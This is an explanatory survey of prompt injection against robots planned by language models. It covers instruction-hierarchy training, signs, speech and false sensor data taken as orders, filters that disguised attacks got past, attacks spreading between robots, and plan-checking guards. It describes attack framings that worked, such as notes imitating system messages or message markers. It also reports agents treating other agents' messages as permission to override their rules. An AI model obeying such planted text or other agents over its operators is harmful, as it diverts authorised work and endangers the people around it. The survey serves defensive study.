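The program that adds the markers can check who sent a message, but the model can't. If the program transcribes speech in the corridor and labels it as a user message, any visitor's words get the same priority as the pharmacist's. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. Ordinary training data can have this effect too, since most recorded conversations show a model obeying its system message.

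### Training examples in which sources conflict

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked one. For example, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish across messages of different rank and trained the model to write the poem that the whole request would have produced. In the second, the instructions conflict, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if no such answer was possible.

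"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a language model to rank instructions by their source. The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety behaviour, rose by more than 30%, even though the training examples contained none. The trained model also refused some harmless requests. A robot with the same fault might ignore a nurse who asks it to wait outside a patient's door.

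*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI dataset, ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. Each training task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as a ban on a certain word, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeys it. A second language model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction, then tests the message and revises it based on the result. The model being trained then produces several answers and earns a reward for those that pass the check.

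Some training tasks look forbidden but are allowed, and the model loses its reward if it refuses them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's score on tests of avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Training on the dataset raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%. But the model did no better when system and developer messages conflicted, and its answers won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model's, down from 71%.

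Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the trained model to check each answer for violations reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1%. About 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked, but people averaged 52 attempts per task. Someone pinning notices in a hospital corridor could also keep trying, and could see from the robot's route which notices worked.

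### Conflicts between goals

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for handling conflicts between two goals, such as the one the notice creates between delivering P1 to Station 101 and delivering it to Station 103. Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals and constraints on how to achieve them. They found that OpenAI's dataset and a similar one from NVIDIA contained no conflicts between goals.

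Chen and colleagues wrote 9,544 examples containing two instructions, each telling the model to process the message that contains the other. For example, the system message might be an instruction to put the user's text inside tags, while the user's message is an instruction to repeat the system message with upper and lower case swapped. The right answer is the user's request placed inside the tags but not carried out. Training made the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. Chen and colleagues compare the higher-ranked instruction to a function in a computer program, and the lower-ranked text to the data it processes.

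Chen and colleagues measured performance when instructions conflicted as a percentage of performance when they didn't. After training, this figure rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, on tasks that differed from the training examples. In one test, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it had read in a project's documentation. The trained model summarised the project and asked before running the command. The researchers didn't test attacks designed specifically to defeat their models.

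They also discuss an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their system messages. A hospital with several robots would likewise need to decide how each robot's planner should rank messages from the other robots.

Other methods vary the examples or the number of ranks. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a language model rewrites half the user prompts to conflict with the system message, and the model being trained has to reason about how the two relate to earn its reward. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five ranks, which make 10 pairs that can conflict, while the hospital robot's six ranks would make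 15.

### What a hierarchy leaves undecided

Guo and colleagues define their ranking as a process of elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

For the hospital robot, the system message first rules out every plan that enters a private office. The pharmacist's order then rules out every plan that doesn't end at Station 101. No remaining plan ends at Station 103, so the model ignores the notice. If a notice instead tells robots to use the east lift, the rule requires the model to comply, because some of the remaining plans use that lift. An attacker can therefore make P1 pass a particular spot without contradicting the system message or the pharmacist.

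Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. A robot can't ignore every instruction it reads, because it should respond to a sign about a wet floor.

The pharmacist's and the cleaner's orders may also both arrive as user messages, with equal authority. In the rules that Guo and colleagues gave the second model, the later of two such instructions replaces the earlier one, so a later order from the cleaner's tablet would replace the pharmacist's. The hospital would need to check both people's permissions before their orders reach the model.

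### A learned ranking compared with an arbiter

An arbiter such as twist_mux ranks a command by its channel, regardless of its content. A language model processes the role markers and the words together, so the wording of a message can affect how much authority the model gives it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who wrote a passage more from its style than from its label. Models represented injected text internally in a similar way to text from the role it imitated. An attack that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, and the degree of role confusion before the model wrote anything predicted whether the attack would succeed.

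An engineer can also read twist_mux's ranking in a file, but can only estimate a model's ranking by testing it on many conflicts.

### The Control Illusion experiment

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether six models would obey the system message in simple conflicts. They added a pair of contradictory formatting instructions to each of 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. One pair asked for at least ten sentences and for fewer than five. The other five pairs concerned English or French, capital or small letters, the number of words, whether to include certain keywords, and how often to use the word "like". The researchers tested each pair both ways round, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. This made 100 tasks × 6 pairs × 2 arrangements = 1,200 prompts, and they wrote a longer, more detailed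 version of each.

A program checked whether each answer followed only the system instruction, only the user's instruction or neither. The obedience rate is the share of answers that followed only the system instruction. An answer in English with a French translation counted as following neither.

The researchers tried three arrangements. In the first, they put only the preferred instruction in the system message. In the second, they repeated the writing task there too, and in the third, they added that the model must always follow the instruction. The table shows percentages.

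| Model | Follows a single instruction (short prompts) | Obeys the emphasised system message (short prompts) | Average obedience in all conflict tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 63.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 49.4 | 45.8 |

The models could follow each instruction on its own, so the low scores come mainly from the conflict between instructions. Larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-4o did worse on average than its smaller version. The models also had biases that could outweigh the ranking. All six tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave keywords out rather than include them.

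The models rarely pointed out the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of its answers, and Qwen 7B in only 0.1%. When the two GPT models mentioned a conflict, they almost never followed the user's instruction, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training. If a robot doesn't mention a conflict, the pharmacist has no chance to settle it and may not find out until P1 is at the wrong station.

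In the 2025 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues reported that better prompts and further training brought only modest improvements.

### Authority, expertise and consensus

Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user message and attributed them to different people. They set a chief executive against an intern, a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, and a majority of experts against a minority. They ran this test on three of the six models and measured

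priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ is the share of answers that followed only the higher-ranked instruction and R₂ is the share that followed only the other. Answers that followed neither drop out. The scores are percentages:

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
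| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

In each model, every social label scored higher than the system role. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from the vast amount of text they are first trained on, while developers add system and user roles later.

The social labels had less effect than the table suggests. The researchers swapped the labels between the two instructions, so a model that ignored them would score about 50%. Qwen's 54.0% for the executive is barely above that, and Claude followed the intern more often than the executive. Only the majority label clearly worked on all three models. The experiment also didn't test a social label in the user message against a conflicting system message, so it doesn't show which one a model would follow.

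Later studies disagree about which labels matter. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing a partner's credentials made only a 6% difference, which could easily be chance, while stating outright whose judgement took precedence made a 35% difference. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that, in all seven sets of questions, models gave in to wrong answers most often when the answers came from "experts". However, those models were answering questions rather than following orders. A notice that claims to come from the hospital's management might therefore influence some planners, and one that also claims the right to redirect robots might influence more.

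Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tried to correct the ranking while the model runs. Their method finds the parts of the network where the lower-ranked text influences the first word of the answer more than the higher-ranked text does. There it strengthens the stored signal from the higher-ranked text and weakens the signal from the lower-ranked text. On Geng and colleagues' conflicting instructions, obedience to the system message rose from below 18% to as much as 92%.

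The method has to be given a ranking of the passages. Zeng and colleagues also used it to make models favour the intern over the executive, so it enforces whatever ranking it receives. A robot's software could supply the ranking after checking who sent each message. In *Who is In Charge?*, a different way of adjusting a model's internal signals strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, whether it came from the system or the user.

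### Results from newer models

Many newer models do much better than the six in *Control Illusion*. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts, the user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, the user gives an ordinary task and the conflicting instruction is in something the model reads, such as an email or a product description.

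The tests in the last column below most resemble the notice about Station 103. They cover tool outputs containing instructions meant to change the details or target of an action the model is allowed to take. All figures are percentages of tests passed.

| Model | System over user | User over tool output | Keeps the permitted details and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
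| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 76.7 |

A language model that obeys its system message may still follow instructions in tool outputs. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% for obeying the system message but 61.2% for resisting text in tool outputs. A hospital that tested its planner only by typing forbidden requests could badly overestimate how well the planner would resist a planted notice.

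Models with published weights, which a hospital could run on its own computers, averaged 55.5% against tool outputs, while closed models averaged 79.3%. But Gemma 4 31B, one of the models with published weights, scored 93.0%, so a hospital that wants its planner to work offline doesn't have to accept a weak one.

A detailed warning about untrusted text raised the average score against tool outputs from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5%, so a warning that protects one planner may not protect another.

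In *Control Illusion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the system message in 29.9% of tests with conflicting formatting instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 91.7% of newer formatting-conflict tests, but the two sets of tests differ too much for more than a rough comparison. Some models still favour the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts.

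Injected text might still redirect Claude Opus 4.6 despite its perfect score against tool outputs, because McCauley and colleagues used a fixed set of messages and didn't adapt them to each model. OpenAI's trained GPT-5-Mini also had a perfect score on a fixed set of injections, but people who could adapt their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of their tasks. A model can also pass some of McCauley and colleagues' tests by refusing to continue, which would keep P1 away from Station 103 without getting it to Station 101.

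Most of these tests use text, but a robot also has a camera. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) found that models that followed system messages well in text didn't necessarily do so when the input included images, even when the instructions conflicted in the same way. The hospital would need to test its planner with photographs of notices as well as typed copies.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

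A robot constitution is a written list of rules that a model uses to judge what a robot should do. Asimov's three laws are a short example, and a hospital could write a longer one about medicines, patients and private rooms. Unlike the training methods above, a constitution doesn't require retraining the model.

Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well a model judges whether instructions are desirable. Each question describes a situation, sometimes based on an image, and gives an instruction. The model judges the instruction first without a constitution and then with one. The score is how often its judgement agrees with people's. The researchers also examined whether automatic amendments improve a constitution, and how to balance specific rules against general ones.

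General rules cover more situations but leave more to the model's judgement. "Avoid harm" applies to almost everything a hospital robot does, but it doesn't settle whether P1 may go to Station 103. A rule that medicines may go only to the station in the pharmacist's order would settle it, provided the planner could identify that order.

The benchmark therefore tests a different ability from ranking instructions by their source. Taking a package to Station 103 is desirable if the pharmacist ordered it. The same order on a planted notice describes the same harmless drive, so a model could agree with people on every ASIMOV question and still follow the notice.

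The constitution also reaches the model as text, so it too needs a message role. If it goes in the system message, hierarchy training gives it some protection, though not much in Qwen 3 235B. The benchmark scores the model's judgements, so a good result doesn't show that the robot's movements will match them. A separate program that checks the finished plan could catch some of the mismatches.

### Models with no ranked sources

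A vision-language-action model maps camera images and a command directly to movements. In the basic design, the command is a single piece of text, with no separate fields for a developer's rules, an operator's order and text from the surroundings, so hierarchy training would have nothing to rank. The model could learn to ignore writing in its images, but it couldn't learn that the pharmacist outranks the cleaner, because both would use the same command field.

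Some robots put a language-model planner above a model of this kind. The planner might rank its sources and pass down a command such as "place the package on the desk". The lower model doesn't receive the pharmacist's order or the reasons for the planner's choice. If the planner has accepted the notice, the lower model will therefore put P1 on the desk at Station 103.

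## When signs, speech and sensor data are taken as orders

A planner can mistake the notice about Station 103 for an order because the notice and the pharmacist's instruction both reach it as text. A text recogniser extracts the words from the camera's picture, and the robot's software adds them to the task description. The language model then writes a plan from the combined text. Prompt injection means placing text or speech where a model will receive it, so that the model takes it as an instruction.

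### How an observation becomes an instruction

A robot may use a separate program to turn signs or speech into text, and another to summarise distance readings in words, such as "obstacle ahead". A vision-language model doesn't need signs converted to text first, because it takes the photograph itself along with the operator's command.

The software can attach a provenance label recording that words came through the camera, but the label can't identify who put up the sign they were on. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a genuine safety warning and a planted instruction both reach the model as pixels, with no mark of their origin.

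A robot still has to follow some signs, so Chang and colleagues added two kinds of text to images: helpful text, such as a warning that a microwave was out of use, and misleading text. They counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's instruction than to the user's. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful text. GPT-4o followed 8% of the misleading text and 65% of the helpful text.

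Chang and colleagues then divided the work among three models. One extracts the instructions in the scene, another decides whether to follow them or the user, and the third writes the plan. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text, although a smaller model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, followed only 38% of the helpful text. The second model judges whether an instruction is plausible in the scene, so it might still accept a believable notice about a closed station.

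Prompt injection differs from attacks on perception, such as small changes to a stop sign that make a car misread it (Li, Zheng and colleagues, *Safety in Embodied AI*, 2026). The planner reads the notice about Station 103 correctly but gives it too much authority, so a sharper camera would only help the attacker by making the notice easier to read.

It also differs from a user's direct request for harm. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) reports that in 2024 a program called RoboPAIR got robots controlled by language models to carry out such requests in every test. A model can defend against these requests by recognising that the action is harmful, but that doesn't help with the notice, which asks only for a harmless drive.

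### Printed notes in front of a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested the paper version of this attack. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. Each model received a photograph and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and had to name an item and a basket, without moving a robot arm. An attack succeeded if the answer matched the attacker's aim.

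Across 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the basket, so text in the picture wasn't enough by itself to change it.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety procedure succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed when the command only named a basket, but they succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o when the command stated the whole rule. The pharmacy might therefore weaken its own order by explaining how the hospital assigns packages to stations, since an outsider could then post a notice with a false update to that explanation.

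In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. A monitor could therefore flag plans whose explanations give a sign as the reason for a new destination, as long as those explanations remain accurate. Qwen's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because in about 80% of the failed attacks on it, its explanation didn't mention the note. Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that it attended less to text in the scene. A larger or brighter notice might work better.

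They also tried three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warn the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the model again whether the plan follows the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text in the photograph | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering text stops the attack but also stops the robot from reading. Samarakoon and colleagues say this would cause problems with medication labels. A delivery robot that can't read "P1" or "Station 101" would need another way to identify them, such as a radio tag and a map.

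### Attacks in a simulated kitchen

A photograph test covers only one of the many decisions a robot makes during a task. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) let simulated robots work in a kitchen for up to 30 steps, with GPT-4o-mini choosing their actions. In the main task, one robot had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg.

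The researchers inserted the false text through one of two channels. In the direct channel, they added it to the task instruction, as if someone had tampered with the robot's job queue. In the indirect channel, they added it to the robot's list of observations, as if the camera had read it on a notice. They framed it in five ways: a bare order, a claim of authority, a notice giving a plausible reason, a false report that interfered with the original task, and text formatted like a robot command.

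They ran the task ten times without an attack and five times for each combination of framing and channel. This table pools the two channels:

| Framing | Attacker's actions completed | Runs in which the robot finished its task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7 of 10 |
| Bare order | 35% | 7 of 10 |
| Claim of authority | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| Plausible notice | 65% | 2 of 10 |
| False report about the task | 10% | 0 of 10 |
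| Robot-command format | 65% | 3 of 10 |

The middle column shows the average share of the attacker's two actions that the robot completed. The false report scored only 10% but did serious damage, because the robot never put anything in the fridge. It treated the fridge as out of order and usually failed to carry out the alternative. The notice about Station 103 is also a false report about the task, but the hospital robot could easily drive to the other station.

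With a bare order, the model completed 50% of the attacker's actions when the order was in the task instruction and 20% when it was among the observations. With the more persuasive versions (the claim of authority, the plausible notice and the command format), the channel changed the result by at most 10 percentage points, so an observation was almost as effective as an instruction.

Longer attacks were harder to carry out through observations. When the attacker wanted four dependent actions instead of two separate ones, the average for those three framings fell from 63% to 15%. When the attack came through the task instruction, the robot still completed 35% to 60% of the sequence. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the part of the system that divides the task into steps reads the instruction, so it can organise the attacker's sequence too.

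In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs with this task, the robot completed both its own task and everything the attacker wanted. A hospital that only checked whether P1 arrived wouldn't detect such an attack.

### Spread between robots

Nagaraja and colleagues' system can also control several robots through one model, which receives all their observations in a single request and returns one action for each robot. The researchers planted the plausible notice in only one robot's observations.

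With two robots, planting the attack in the first robot's observations led the second to carry out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. Planting it in the second robot's observations never affected the first. With three robots, an attack on the first spread to each of the others in three of five runs, while an attack on the last didn't spread.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the robots in the request, suggesting that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the second robot's observations. This is doubtful, because a language model normally reads a whole request before it starts to answer. The model may instead tend to give extra jobs to the robot listed later. When both robots' observations contained the notice, the second robot still averaged 7.2 of the attacker's actions per run, counting repeated attempts,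 compared with 2.4 for the first.

This makes an attack hard to trace. If the hospital ran two delivery robots in this way, one could read the planted notice and carry on with its own delivery while the other took P1 to Station 103. Staff would probably inspect the robot that went to the wrong place, even though its camera had recorded nothing unusual.

Giving each robot its own request to the model stopped the spread. When the robots shared a request, the second robot carried out an attacker's action in three of five new runs. With separate requests, it did so in none of five, and the share of the attacker's actions that the team completed fell from 90% to 50%. The remaining 50% came from the first robot, which still obeyed the notice in its own observations.

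The robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. In three of the five runs with separate requests, the attacker's actions appeared in the second robot's subtasks, but that robot kept to its original task. Nagaraja and colleagues then tried 12 reworded attacks. The last presented the attacker's action as a way to protect the food. It spread through the shared memory and worked in one of five runs, after the robot had finished its task. Ending a robot's session as soon as it finishes would prevent this. Separate memories would probably help too, but the researchers didn't test them, and robots that share nothing are worse at dividing up work.

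Five runs are too few for precise rates. The same two-robot attack with a shared request spread in all five runs the first time it was tested and in three of five the second time. An attack that spreads 45% of the time would not spread in any of the five runs in about one of every 20 such tests. The difference between separate and shared requests is plausible because the mechanism is clear, but a result of 0% doesn't mean that the attack can't spread.

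OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was also about two years old when this study appeared in August 2026, and many newer models rank their instructions much more reliably. The text entered the robot's observations without passing through a camera, so Nagaraja and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for this system.

### Labels, speech and false sensor readings

Dorzhiev's study from June 2026 used five models and many more runs. A simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2 read a label on an object and drove to zone A or zone B. The genuine label named zone A, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove towards zone B. One false label openly overrode the earlier instruction, another imitated a system message, and a third imitated the markers that separate messages in a model's input. Dorzhiev ran each of them 100 times on each model. The success rates are percentages:

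| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | About 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 284 billion | 99 | 93 | 61 |

Larger models weren't consistently better at resisting the attacks. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model failed every time, while two models of intermediate size resisted the open override completely. Dorzhiev suggests that training taught these two to recognise the typical wording of an override but not text that imitates the structure of a prompt. The models come from different companies that use different training methods, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

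The 100 runs repeated the same text on settings meant to make the model give the same answer each time. They measure how consistently one label works, so they don't show how a model would respond to 100 different labels. Dorzhiev also counted 15 of the DeepSeek runs as failed attacks because the model took more than eight seconds to answer. Without them, DeepSeek's rate would be 61 out of 85, or 72%, instead of 61%.

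The robot also had no separate operator and took its ordinary orders from the label, so the false text arrived in the same message as the genuine order. A planner that received the pharmacist's order separately would at least have two sources to rank.

Speech worked in much the same way. Dorzhiev generated spoken versions of the three attacks, transcribed them with the speech recogniser Whisper and gave the results to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two attacks succeeded in all 30 runs and the third in 29. The third attack's transcription had a word error rate of 92%, but the model still identified where the speaker wanted the robot to go. Poor speech recognition is therefore not a reliable defence. The recordings were clean synthetic speech, so it isn't clear how well a voice in a noisy corridor would work.

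Dorzhiev also attacked the robot's range sensor, which measures the distance to nearby objects. A program divided the readings into eight directions, described each as clear or close, and put the description in the system message. False readings made the robot turn or stop in all 90 runs, including some where the way ahead was clear.

This attack supplies false information instead of a false order, but the system message gives that information the highest rank the model recognises. The model had no camera image, earlier readings or other data to check it against. The attacker needs permission to publish on the robot's internal sensor channel. Dorzhiev acknowledges that in an unprotected ROS 2 system, someone with that access could send speeds straight to the wheels. False readings are harder to notice than direct wheel commands because the planner issues the resulting commands and the log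 shows a sensible reason for them. The access controls in SROS2 would block both attacks if the hospital turned them on.

### A filter that missed 58 of 570 attempts

Dorzhiev built a filter for text from labels and speech. It first checks the text against fixed rules for suspicious words and patterns. Text that breaks no rule goes straight to the robot's planner. The filter blocks any message that names both zones and sends other suspicious messages to a second language model, which decides whether they are malicious.

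In a small test, the filter stopped all the known attacks and passed all 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each disguise 30 times. In 58 of the 570 attempts, or 10.2%, the text got past the filter and the robot went to the wrong zone.

All 58 successful messages came from two of the disguises, one of which worked 30 times out of 30 and the other 28. An attacker who found either would succeed almost every time, so the 10.2% average reflects Dorzhiev's choice of disguises more than the risk from a persistent attacker. Messages in three other disguises also got past the filter, but the planner didn't follow them. The second model didn't examine any of the 58 because the first stage had classified them as clean. Sending every message to the second model might catch more attacks, but it would add a delay and probably cause some false alarms.

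The rule about naming both zones provided much of the protection, but it would be awkward in a hospital. A pharmacist who wrote "take P1 to Station 103 instead of Station 101" would break it. None of the 20 harmless commands named two zones, so the test couldn't reveal this problem.

### Coding agents that control a robot arm

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested much newer systems in November 2026. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. Here the agents used programs to control a robot arm, and they could also read emails, web pages and files. The benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks in five settings, including an office and a laboratory. The researchers ran GPT-6-Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, along with GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra, all inside OpenAI's coding program Codex.

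Prompt injection accounts for 11 of the 36 tasks, judging by the reported percentages. In each, the user made a harmless request that required the agent to read something containing the attacker's text. That text was in emails, driver software output, or updates presented as coming from the robot's manufacturer, never on a sign or in speech.

In simulation, the injections succeeded in 9 or 10 of the 11 cases (81.8% or 90.9%), depending on the model and its settings. No agent refused a task or asked the user for confirmation. More reasoning didn't help, since 10 of the 11 injections succeeded against GPT-6-Astra at both the lowest and the highest effort.

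These results seem surprising because some older models scored almost perfectly on tests of instruction ranking. One possible reason is that some of the injected text supplied a false fact instead of a competing order. In one case, an email gives a false limit for how far a joint of the arm can turn, and the agent is meant to copy it into the robot's settings. A model trained to ignore orders in emails may still use false claims in them. The notice about Station 103 could work the same way, by stating only that Station 101 has closed.

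A changed setting can also outlast the task. The lower joint limit would restrict every later job until somebody corrected it, whereas a diverted package affects one delivery. If an agent can write to the file that holds the robot's safety limits, a single email could weaken all of them.

Sun and Zhang tested injections only in simulation. They ran five other tasks on a real arm, once each, with GPT-6-Astra. In two of them, such as wiping an electronic component with a wet tissue, something in the scene made an ordinary request unsafe. In the other three, the user asked for offensive drawings or writing. The agent completed all five, so a real arm can carry out unsafe plans.

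### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The published rates run from 5% to 100%, which makes it tempting to conclude that one robot is 20 times safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same kind of success, under similar conditions, and measure it accurately. The studies of robots differ on nearly all of these points:

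| Study | What counts as success | Where the attacker's text enters |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | The plan is closer to the text's instruction than to the user's | An image |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | The model names the item and basket the attacker wanted | A photograph of a printed note |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | The share of the attacker's actions that simulated robots complete | The task instruction or the list of observations |
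| Dorzhiev | A simulated robot makes the movement the attacker wanted | The task message or the sensor description |
| Sun and Zhang | The scene becomes unsafe, or the agent saves a changed setting | Emails, updates and driver output |

If a robot breaks the mug but not the egg in every run, Nagaraja and colleagues' measure gives 50%. The same behaviour would score 100% in a study that counted any unsafe action, and 0% in one that required the whole attack to succeed.

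The number of attempts also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared an attack method given one try per request with another given 392 tries, only one of which had to succeed. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Most of the robot studies report average success over separate trials, but a notice on a hospital wall has another chance of working each time a robot passes.

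Errors in judging whether attacks succeeded can also distort the figures. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the program that judges the results is right 80% of the time for both. It still reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Nagaraja and colleagues checked actions against the simulator's state, while Sun and Zhang used human reviewers, so their errors may differ too.

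Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the task and the definition stay the same. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, a warning protected Gemini against the notes better than it protected GPT-4o. Their figures don't show that GPT-4o is safer than GPT-6-Astra, which received emails instead of notes and could use a whole computer.

To test its own planner, the hospital would have to count how often P1 reaches a station the pharmacist didn't choose and, separately, how often it fails to reach Station 101. A check such as AuthGuard-R, which compares the plan with a signed mission, addresses only the first outcome.

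## Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

Any planner may eventually follow a planted notice, so a hospital can put a separate program between the planner and the motors to decide which actions go ahead. Chepuri and Srivastava built AuthGuard-R on the principle that the language model may propose actions but can't authorize them. The operator authorizes actions, and the program must store those permissions where the model can't change them.

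Such a program can check whether an action is safe and whether the operator authorised it. The drive to Station 103 is safe, but the operator did not authorise it. Driving P1 to Station 101 at full speed through a crowd would be authorised but unsafe.

Chepuri and Srivastava call the Station 103 case safety-compliant mission hijacking, and define it as a product of three terms that are each 0 or 1:

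hijacking = X × SA × (1 − AA).

X is 1 if the robot can execute the plan, SA is 1 if every action passes the safety check, and AA is 1 if the operator authorised every action. The plan for Station 103 gives 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so it counts as hijacked. One unauthorised action makes AA 0, so a robot that delivered P1 correctly but recorded video in a private office on the way would also count as hijacked.

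### How RoboGuard turns rules into conditions

A rule such as "do not harm humans" is of little use to a program that has no information about where the humans are. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which rewrites general rules as conditions about the robot's current surroundings. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard the rules and a list of the commands the robot accepts. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

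While the robot works, its mapping software keeps a graph showing which places connect and from which place the robot can reach each object. A language model reads the rules and the graph, reasons through each rule, and writes conditions in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes this notation as one of the main languages for specifying robot behaviour.

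Suppose the hospital robot's map shows a chemical spill in Corridor C. From the rule about hazardous areas, the model could write

G(!goto(corridor_C)),

where G means "always" and ! means "not". The robot must never go to Corridor C. To stop the robot from blocking a fire exit, the model could write

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit))),

where F means "eventually". If the robot goes to the exit, it must later do something other than stay there.

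The model that writes these conditions never receives the user's instructions, so a deceptive order can't mislead this model the way it can mislead the planner. But the model still receives the map, which the robot builds from its sensors.

RoboGuard joins the conditions into one formula,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

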